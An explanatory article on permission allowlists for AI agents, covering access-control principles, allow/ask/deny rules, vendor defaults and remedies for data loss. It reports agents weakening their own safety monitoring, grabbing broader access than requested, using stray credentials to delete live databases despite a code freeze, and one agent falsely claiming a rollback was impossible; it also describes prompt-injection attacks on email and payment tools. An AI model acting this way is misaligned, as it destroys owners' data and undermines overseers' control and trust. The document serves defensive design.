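# Action allowlists for AI agents: which operations to forbid, and how to tell agents from people

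## Agents, tool calls and permission lists

An action allowlist is a list of the operations that an AI agent may carry out. Software around the agent checks each requested operation against the list and refuses anything not on it. A firm might use one to let an agent read a calendar and draft letters but not delete a database or mail customer files to a stranger. The idea comes from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what on a shared machine. The main rules of access control are decades older than AI agents, but agents are a new kind of program to control because they choose their steps as they go instead of following steps that a developer wrote beforehand.

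### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) mentions that he gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter. He settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". More fully, an agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, step by step, towards a goal that a user has set.

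The model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *How tool use works*, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to request them. A host program, also called a harness, sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with stated arguments. The host program runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. The model then either issues another call or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

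A permission list applies after an agent requests an operation and before that operation runs. With some tools, the firm using the agent cannot intervene at that point. Web search and code execution often run on the model provider's own machines, and Anthropic explains that the host program usually receives notice of such an operation only after it is complete. The firm can leave such a tool switched off, but its host program cannot inspect individual calls before they run.

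### From the model to the stored data

Suppose a firm gives its staff an office assistant with four tools. `read_record` opens entries in the firm's records system, `send_email` sends an email, `delete_file` removes a file, and `run_command` passes a text command to the operating system to execute. An employee asks the assistant to send a summary of March's records to Alice, a business partner outside the firm.

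The model first requests `read_record` with "March" as the argument. Many products send this request in the format of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released by Anthropic in 2024 for connecting models to tools. According to a page of its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call contains only the tool's name, its arguments, and some technical details about the software that sent it. The host program passes the call to the code behind the tool, which the protocol calls a server. The server contacts the records application and attaches a credential, which is a password, key, token or login session that the application accepts as proof of who is asking. The application looks up what the account may do, fetches the March entries from its database and returns them to the server. The server and host program pass the text back to the model, which writes the summary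 and then requests `send_email` with Alice's address and the summary as arguments.

A check can stand at five places along this path:

| Place | What a check there can use | Example of a refusal | What lies out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools offered to the model | Tool names, the user's account | Leave `delete_file` off the list | Arguments, since the model has not yet made a call |
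| Host program | The task, the conversation, the call and its arguments | Hold `send_email` until the employee approves the recipient | What the tool's code does afterwards |
| Code behind the tool | The call, its arguments, the credential | Reject `read_record` for any month but March | The rest of the conversation and calls to other tools |
| Receiving application | The login, the operation, its arguments | Refuse payroll records to this account | The task that gave rise to the request |
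| Stored data | The account that opens the file or database | Refuse to write to a read-only file | Often, which user the application is serving |

The host program is the natural place to check whether a tool call fits the task, because the Model Context Protocol keeps the full conversation with the host and gives each server only the context it needs. Rules in the receiving application cover every request for its records, whichever program sent it, so they still apply when someone connects a second agent whose host program doesn't check calls carefully.

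Permission at one of these places does not carry over to the next. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of an agent, similar to the office assistant, that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a designated recipient. They identify separate decisions for reading the records, passing them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a second agent for review, and delivering the result, so an agent allowed to open a document is not necessarily allowed to send it.

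A developer could also train the model to refuse forbidden operations. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider such training worthwhile but rarely sufficient, because its guarantee is statistical. If a model denied unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers could search for the inputs it fails on. They therefore want conventional software outside the model to enforce the rules, so that the same request under the same rule gets the same answer.

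Most of the five places are in the application layer, where a program handles a request's content, such as the login, the operation and its arguments. Network equipment works at a lower level. It can detect that the assistant's computer has connected to the mail service, but with ordinary encryption it cannot read whether the message is for Alice or somebody else. The operation is also hard to identify when an agent uses a web browser, because its tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a click has no fixed meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues call it nonsensical to write rules at that level. They point instead to ceLLMate, a research system that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks cause the browser to send, where the operation can be identified.

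### Who is asking, and what they may do

When the application receives the request for March's records, it checks who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, illustrates authorization with an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might not let a reservation clerk print the list, even one with a genuine login, so that the right level of management reviews any police request for it.

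Using an agent adds a step, because the user passes some of their authority to it. Zhou and Zhang use "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the agent receives for a task, and "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or a wider grant. Even if the employee in the example is entitled to read every record the firm holds, the grant for Alice's summary only needs to cover March.

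The US National Security Agency's security guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations of the protocol have no authentication, and that those with authentication often lack separate rights to create, read, update and delete. Without separate rights, an assistant that can read a record can also delete it. Servers are supposed to implement access controls under the specification, but the NSA points out that, according to the protocol's own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

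### Allowlists, denylists and three principles from 1975

An allowlist permits only the operations it names, while a denylist permits everything except the operations it names. For the office assistant, allowing `read_record` and `send_email` has the same result today as forbidding `delete_file` and `run_command`. The results differ when somebody adds a fifth tool, such as one that shares a folder by public link. The assistant can use the new tool at once under the denylist, but under the allowlist the tool stays blocked until a person reviews it and adds it to the list.

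Saltzer and Schroeder favored allowlists. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that an error in a rule that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while an error in a rule that excludes tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. But an allowlist interrupts work whenever a task needs an operation that nobody foresaw, and agents are good at finding unforeseen routes to a goal.

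Under least privilege, the second principle, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Alice's summary requires only access to March's records and permission to send one message to one address.

Working out that set was easier for older software. A phone app performs a fixed range of tasks, so its developer can declare the permissions when the user installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage software projects. The agent needs access to that page and its comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. Nobody can draw up the right set before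 the user has stated the task, and the next request may change it.

The third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority may have changed since. The Model Context Protocol specification has a similar rule for identifiers. When a tool creates a shopping basket and returns its number, the server should check the caller's right to that basket on each later call, because the number identifies the basket but doesn't prove a right to use it. Complete mediation also implies, in the words of the 1975 paper, "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request", which was already a demanding standard for a password typed at a terminal.

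### The confused deputy

A program can pass both authentication and authorization checks and still do harm on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, recounts a story he calls nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that directory, and allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing information.

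Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for each file. Its code was correct when written but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission. Tymshare's first repair let a program explicitly select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. A user who was not allowed to change the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

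The office assistant is the same kind of deputy. It has the employee's access to records and mail, and it also reads text that other people wrote. If one of March's records contains a planted instruction to forward the whole file to another address (security researchers call this prompt injection), the assistant may issue the call, and the mail service will receive a valid login and a permitted operation. The assistant is more exposed than the compiler because any text it reads can affect what it does next, whereas the troublesome file name reached the compiler through an input meant for file names.

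### Two problems

The first problem is deciding which operations to list. Alice's summary requires `read_record` and `send_email`, which together can release any record to anyone. Removing `send_email` would protect the records but make the task impossible. `run_command` is a single entry on the list, but one command can delete a file and another can send it elsewhere. A list of tool names is therefore of little use until someone has worked out what each operation can change or disclose, and with which arguments. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according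 to the programme entry for a November conference talk by co-author Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

The second problem is knowing whether a request comes from an agent. The firm may well want a stricter rule for the assistant than for the employee, such as forbidding only the assistant to delete records. The records application must tell the two apart to apply such a rule, but it receives the same credential from both when the assistant uses the employee's login. Booth and colleagues propose exploring how access systems might distinguish agent identities from human ones, beginning with agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a possible later stage.

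## Which operations to forbid, allow or send for approval

The office assistant might use `delete_file` on a draft it made a minute ago or on the firm's only copy of a contract, so whoever writes the list has to sort operations by effect, not by tool name. Five tests are enough to sort most operations: whether anyone can undo the effect, whether information leaves the organisation, how much one call can affect, whether the call commits money or creates a legal obligation, and whether it changes permissions, credentials or monitoring.

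### Five tests of an operation's effect

A mistake that someone can undo usually does far less harm than a permanent one. As an example of an irreversible side effect, *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives a command that "deletes, overwrites, sends, publishes, or otherwise commits state". Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, but a deletion may be reversible if there is a backup. It also matters whose work the agent would destroy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but allows it to delete jobs that it created earlier in the same session.

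Irreversible operations seem to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. A rule requiring approval for every such call would seldom interrupt anyone. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers keep earlier versions of their files. An agent that mostly sends email would probably have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

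An operation can do harm by disclosing information even if it changes nothing. In the same sample, Claude rated retrieving and displaying patients' medical records at 4.4 on a ten-point risk scale, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications at 3.6. Who receives the information matters most. Claude Code's classifier blocks messages that contain sensitive details unless the user has authorized sharing those details with that recipient. Information may also need to be restricted within the firm, since most colleagues have no right to see payroll records.

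Scale matters too, because one call can affect a single file or thousands. In a shared temporary folder, Claude Code's defaults block deletion by a pattern matching many file names, but deleting one specifically named file does not trigger that rule. The classifier also blocks some sweeping deletions when it cannot work out what they would remove. In one case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs on a shared computing cluster. Many small calls can add up to the same damage, so the total needs a limit as well as each call. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) attaches a budget to each permission. If an agent has permission for one bank transfer, the system refuses a second.

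Payments and contracts bind the firm, even if a bank or court might later release it. Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude operate websites in a browser, will not make purchases, carry out financial trades or create accounts, whatever permissions the user has set, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Opening an account usually means accepting the provider's terms, even when the account is free. Claude Code's default rules deal mainly with code, data and computing infrastructure, so a firm that copied them for an office assistant with a payment tool would have to add rules about money.

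Changes to permissions, credentials or monitoring need the strictest rules because they weaken the checks on everything the agent does afterwards. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A rule enforced outside the model applies however the agent interprets such an instruction. Claude Code's defaults for such changes cover granting access to cloud accounts, disabling automated checks on code, approving the agent's own proposed changes, and starting another agent that runs without approval or isolation. Agents can also choose broader access than the user intended. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

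OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional reviewer that checks for similar risks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists private data sent to untrusted destinations, searches for credentials, broad or lasting weakening of security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

### Allow, ask or deny

Permission systems commonly turn these judgements into one of three outcomes. "Allow" runs the call immediately, "ask" holds it until a person approves it, and "deny" blocks it with no option to approve it.

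The system can allow an operation that raises no concern under any of the five tests. If an operation raises a concern but ordinary tasks need it, the system should ask for approval, provided that a person can judge the call from what the prompt displays. An employee can quickly tell whether a summary should go to Alice but may be unable to judge a forty-line script, so a prompt about the script would add delay and little safety. Prompts are also less useful when they are frequent; users approve 97% of those in Claude Code.

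It makes sense to forbid operations that the agent's normal work never requires, and those where a mistaken approval would be much worse than having a person do the job. Forbidding the agent from doing something doesn't necessarily stop its user from doing it. For example, Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

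For agents that work overnight with nobody to ask for approval, Anthropic offers a mode called `dontAsk`, which refuses nearly every call that would otherwise prompt the user. The agent can still perform read-only operations and anything the user has approved in advance, so the mode is close to a pure allowlist.

Several rules may match the same call. In Claude Code, deny rules override ask rules, which override allow rules, however specific each one is. An administrator who denies every command of a cloud provider's program therefore cannot allow just the one that lists files, according to Anthropic. Codex also applies the most restrictive matching decision, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Under both systems, a forgotten rule is more likely to block work than to allow harm, but making an exception requires rewriting the broad rule.

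The table below gives one possible sorting for the office assistant, supposing the firm has added tools for payments, contracts and account settings.

| Operation | Tool | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read March's records for Alice's summary | `read_record` | Allow | The task needs them, and reading changes nothing |
| Read payroll records | `read_record` | Deny | The assistant's work never needs them, and it might repeat them in a later message |
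| Send Alice the summary | `send_email` | Ask | The text leaves the firm for good, but the employee can check it quickly |
| Email every customer | `send_email` | Deny | One error reaches everybody, and staff can send mailings themselves |
| Delete a draft that the assistant made today | `delete_file` | Allow | The loss is limited to the assistant's own recent work |
| Delete an older file from the shared drive | `delete_file` | Ask | A colleague may still need it |
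| Delete last night's backup | `delete_file` | Deny | The backup makes other deletions reversible |
| Restructure the test database | `run_command` | Allow | It holds invented data, and the firm can rebuild it |
| Restructure the live database | `run_command` | Ask | A mistake could stop everyone's work |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Payments | Ask | It commits money, and a person can confirm the recipient and amount |
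| Accept a contract | Contracts | Deny | Only certain staff may take on legal obligations for the firm |
| Give another account access to the records | Account settings | Deny | It widens what other people or programs can do later |
| Switch off the assistant's activity log | Account settings | Deny | Later mistakes would leave no trace |

The three `delete_file` rows have three different outcomes, so a rule that names only the tool would get at least two of them wrong. Another firm could reasonably choose differently. A marketing department, for example, might have its assistant ask for approval before a customer mailing, since mailings are part of its normal work.

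### When the same command needs different rules

The same command may work on both the test database and the live one. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a live database. The company attributes such cases to an overeager model that took initiative its user did not intend. To treat the two databases differently, a check must identify which one the command will reach. The firm can name its live systems in a rule. It can also give the assistant a credential that works only on the test system, so the live database rejects the command even if the rule fails to recognise it.

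Whether an agent should be allowed to send data often depends on the destination. Programmers upload, or "push", code to their team's shared repository many times a day, but pushing the same code to a public repository would leak it. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and Anthropic lets an organisation list the repositories, storage and domains it trusts. Until someone fills in that list, the classifier may block routine internal work. Listing a destination covers only sending data there, so deleting things there or using its credentials still has to pass the other tests.

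Whether to allow a payment depends on the arguments passed to the tool as well as the tool itself. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. Text planted elsewhere tells the agent to send $100 to another account. Both requests use the same tool and the same amount, so a list of permitted tool names would allow both. Their system also checks where the recipient's details came from, and accepts only those in the bill the user specified.

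### The argument between allowlists and denylists

The main objection to an allowlist is that it blocks useful work nobody foresaw. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to answer an email and attach a named file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files to find the right one. A list based on the original request could easily omit the search, and the agent would then fail at an ordinary task. A denylist would allow the search, since nobody would think to forbid searching the user's own drive.

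Refusals and prompts may also lead people to widen the list until it hardly restricts anything. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that an operating system executes. It says 5% allow any such command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, programs that can run almost any code, which it considers essentially equivalent. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the result, but a list that allows an interpreter does offer little protection.

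A denylist permits harm that nobody foresaw. Claude Code's list of blocked actions shows how hard it is to write a complete one. Version 2.1.257 added to the list several ways of reaching beyond the agent's workspace, including reading the host machine's credentials. Version 2.1.261 added links to public sharing services that carry private content inside the web address. The earlier list had not spelled out these risks, even though Anthropic specialises in AI agents, so a firm writing its own list would probably miss more. Deny rules for shell commands are also weak because they match the text of a command, and the same program can often be started in another way. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

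Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful permission. This still favours allowlists, especially where damage is permanent, but a firm can use different kinds of list for different systems. In a folder whose earlier versions the firm keeps, the damage from an unforeseen command may take an hour to repair, so it is reasonable to allow most operations and forbid a few. The case for an allowlist is stronger for mail and payment systems, because a single unforeseen call there may do damage that can't be repaired.

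According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands freely in its workspace, but network access is off by default. If an organisation turns it on with a destination filter, the agent can reach only the outside sites that someone has added to the allowlist, and deny rules override allow rules. Administrators can also list which permission profiles, or named sets of rights, users may select. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that every other profile is then unavailable, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions. This protects against new profiles that grant too many rights, but it also blocks better ones until somebody approves them.

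In ToolFence, a model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions writes a narrow allowlist for the task, and conventional software enforces it. If the list lacks a step, a separate model can add it after deciding that the request requires it. Li and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with prompt injection. With the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without ToolFence and never with it, while performance on tasks without an attack fell by 2.0 percentage points. So an allowlist that can grow during a task need not refuse much useful work, but its protection depends partly on a model's judgement.

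### Defaults in four products

Vendors have chosen different defaults. The table compares Claude Code, Claude in Chrome, Codex and Salesforce's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes. The Codex and Agentforce Vibes entries date from June and July 2026. For Agentforce Vibes, the table shows the mode that Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* recommends as a starting point. For Claude in Chrome, it shows the mode in which Anthropic says the side panel of its Cowork product starts.

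| Product and mode | Runs without asking | Asks a person | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Read-only actions, edits in the working folder, and other actions that pass the classifier | The first read outside the working folder, anything under an ask rule, and actions after repeated blocks | Production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, new access rights, sensitive data sent outside |
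| Codex, Auto preset | Reading, editing and running commands in the workspace | Edits outside the workspace, network access, connected tools with a "destructive" label | Changes to its settings folder and the project's version history |
| Agentforce Vibes, "Run safe defaults" | Read-only actions and shell commands on its list | File edits, other commands, and tools that write, deploy or delete | No standing prohibitions |
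| Claude in Chrome, "Automatically approve" | Actions that pass Claude's safety check | Opening financial sites, entering sensitive information, granting authorizations, changing permission settings | Purchases, trades, new accounts, permanent deletion |

The browser agent has the strictest prohibitions on financial transactions and deletion. It works on live accounts, where a purchase or an emptied mailbox takes effect immediately, while coding agents usually work on files with a saved history. Codex's defaults depend on whether a folder has such a history. OpenAI recommends the Auto preset for version-controlled folders and a read-only mode for others.

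Claude Code used to ask the user by default before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode for several groups of subscribers, and it later extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow most of the operations that used to prompt the user. Scripted runs with no mode set start in manual mode instead, and refuse any call that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

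Some defaults depend on how tools and commands are labeled. Codex always asks for approval before it uses a connected tool marked as destructive, but this only works if the tool's developer has marked it. Agentforce Vibes permits certain categories of shell command, including "Salesforce CLI", the company's own command-line program. An administrator would need to check which of that program's commands run without a prompt.

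All four products also have a mode that switches off most of the checks, but they differ in which prohibitions still apply. Claude Code still enforces its deny rules, whereas Salesforce warns that the command list in Agentforce Vibes has no effect once a user bypasses approvals. Codex's full-access setting removes the approvals and the sandbox, the operating-system barrier that confines the agent to its workspace. Anthropic states that Claude in Chrome needs explicit permission for authorizations and sensitive information in every mode, yet the same guide describes one mode as never pausing to ask. A firm that relies on any of these rules should test them in the most permissive mode its staff can select, or disable that mode. Claude Code administrators can disable it through settings that users cannot override.

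## Blocking deletion and making it reversible

A browser agent doesn't need to delete anything permanently, but an agent that maintains software has to remove old files and test data. Several such agents have destroyed live data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. A firm can prevent an agent from deleting data, or make sure that someone can restore whatever the agent deletes. The best-documented cases show that most firms need some of both.

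### Three deletions and a mistaken report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a platform that writes and hosts apps. The agent wiped the app's database of executive contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, puts the deletion about nine days into the work. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything. He had repeated the instruction, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated exploits. But nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The agent needed no special credential because it reached the data through the platform, which did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one.

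The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. An agent's claim that data is permanently lost is therefore unreliable, and the owner should ask the provider before giving up or rebuilding.

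At PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, the agent used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in April 2026 in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it took from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it covered the company's whole account at Railway, its cloud provider. One request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs use the service, deleted the live database in nine seconds, with no confirmation required. Crane had written rules against destructive commands into the project, and concluded that such prompts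 are "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane and Railway disagree about the rest. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions, and that the backups disappeared because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says narrower tokens existed, though the process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. He also says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but the company held separate offsite copies for disaster recovery.

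Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both parties later said the data was back. In the meantime, drivers had arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had little reason to expect the data to be recovered. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks about a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee answers that such deletions are immediate and permanent.

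AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the schema, the structure of the tables. The permissions worked as the developer had set them, but the agent chose the wrong target. It ran a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a schema. The command required the address of a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent supplied the live one. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The only safeguard was a warning in the documentation not to enter the same address twice. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. A denylist of commands with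 "delete" in their names would not have blocked this command, since its stated purpose was a comparison.

An AI agent probably did not cause the deletion in the fourth case. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit of a reality series. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated Aftonbladet's claim that hundreds of days of work were lost. Five days later, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that the broadcaster's own investigation had found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the series needs a new edit and won't appear until 2027. The case therefore offers no agent task or credential to examine, but a tested backup would have saved the edit regardless of who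 deleted it.

### What collections of incidents can measure

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera, is the largest attempt to count such cases. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, AI-safety research, the security press and forum threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

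In most of these cases, by their account, the agent put finishing its task ahead of the organisation's security. In 65 incidents, agents deleted or destroyed code, and most of these involved coding agents that worked without a confirmation step. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures reported in GitHub issues and found that the most consequential ones arose in ordinary tasks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. In 25 of them, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment or file path. In another 27, it took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope.

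None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody reports how many tasks agents completed without harm. Halamish and Tokarev think that many incidents never become public, especially those that a firm can quietly reverse. Dramatic incidents do become public, but the accounts sometimes contain mistakes. Their entry on PocketOS lists some data as permanently lost, which conflicts with Railway's account. Their category counts add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, so the share of deletions is uncertain too. Cyera sells data protection, so it has a reason to present the problem as large.

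The growth in reports is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* reports 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Both counts could have risen even if each agent had become safer, as long as enough more people were using agents.

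Benchmarks can give rates because researchers count every run. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. But that is the highest figure from a test built to expose such behaviour, so a firm can't use it to predict its own losses. The collections are more useful as lists of accidents to plan for.

### Remedies, replayed on the PocketOS deletion

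**Credentials without delete rights.** The firm applies least privilege to the agent's credential and keeps all other credentials off the machine where the agent works. If Crane's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion and the live database would have stayed up. The agent might have kept looking for another token, so removing other credentials from the machine matters as much as narrowing this one.

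How far a customer can restrict a token depends on the provider. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, which a customer can narrow to one environment. These restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to restrict which operations it permits. A token for the staging environment would have protected the live volume but still let the agent delete the staging one. Prisma plans a service that carries out database changes remotely, so that an agent can request a change without holding the database credentials. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has those credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

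**Separating live and test systems.** PocketOS already had a staging environment, but one token gave access to both staging and the live system. In the replay, the agent's machine holds only test credentials. The agent searches the disk, finds one and deletes a test volume, which the team can rebuild. Separation would also have protected the developer in the July 2026 case, because the agent could not have connected to the live database. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation within 72 hours of Lemkin's loss. Separation adds a step, because a person or a release system has to move approved changes to the live system.

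Separation doesn't protect one colleague's test work from another's agent. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user approved deleting three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it deleted three others, possibly along with unsaved work. Under such an approval, the service should delete only the named machines.

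**Backups under another credential.** A separate program copies the data to an account that the agent's credential cannot reach, and somebody regularly tests that the copies can be restored. In the replay, the agent's request still takes PocketOS offline, but the company restores last night's copy and loses at most a day of bookings. If the same credential can reach both the original and the copies, they can be deleted together. *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, by deepakness, quotes the founder of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, as saying that a single infrastructure command removed two and a half years of submissions and the automated snapshots.

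Some providers protect backups from deletion. Laravel's *Delete a database snapshot* states that nobody can delete its automatic backups while point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to a chosen moment, is switched on. A firm that relies on this should also deny its agents permission to switch off point-in-time recovery.

With **recoverable deletion**, the service takes the data out of use but keeps it, as a computer's recycle bin does. PocketOS's bookings would still have vanished from the screen, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have restored the volume in full. The agent's credential must not include the right to delete the retained data permanently.

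**Delayed deletion.** The service schedules permanent removal for later and lets someone cancel before then. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to cancel, but its API deleted at once, and the agent used the API. Railway now applies the same delay to every deletion, including deletions of backups. It also emails the workspace's administrator a link that cancels the removal, according to a support reply in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*. The customer, egartei5, had deleted a database service by accident, then reattached the intact volume and put the website back online while the volume was still scheduled for removal.

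A delay is useful only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. The agent deleted PocketOS's data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. Crane would have had plenty of time, but a firm whose staff first looked on Monday would have been too late. The delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody is watching, including holidays. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked Railway about a project deleted months earlier and received an automated reply that the company does not restore data that users have deleted.

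If a firm can manage only two of these measures, I expect separate credentials for live systems and independent backups to help most, because together they prevent many of the outages and limit the loss from the rest.

### Losses that these remedies miss

An agent can destroy data without deleting anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Overwriting and other harmful writes accounted for 44%, ahead of deletion at 39%. Some agents had replaced working code with placeholders or cut files down to nothing. The remedies cover different kinds of loss:

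| How the data is lost | Credential without delete rights | Delayed deletion of the volume | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the whole volume | Prevents it | Restores everything within the window | Restores the last copy |
| A migration drops tables | Prevents it only if the agent also lacks the right to change the schema | No help, since the volume still exists | Restores the last copy |
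| The agent overwrites a file or record | No help, since writing is a separate right | No help | Restores it if someone notices before the good copies expire |
| The agent shortens an expiry period | No help if the agent may change the setting | No help unless the delay also covers expired data | Restores the data unless the same rule governs the copies |

The closest equivalent to a recycle bin for overwritten data is version history, which programmers keep for their code but which is less common for database records. Files on a personal computer are more exposed because no cloud provider holds a spare copy. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had full access with no sandbox, tried to set up a temporary folder, and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

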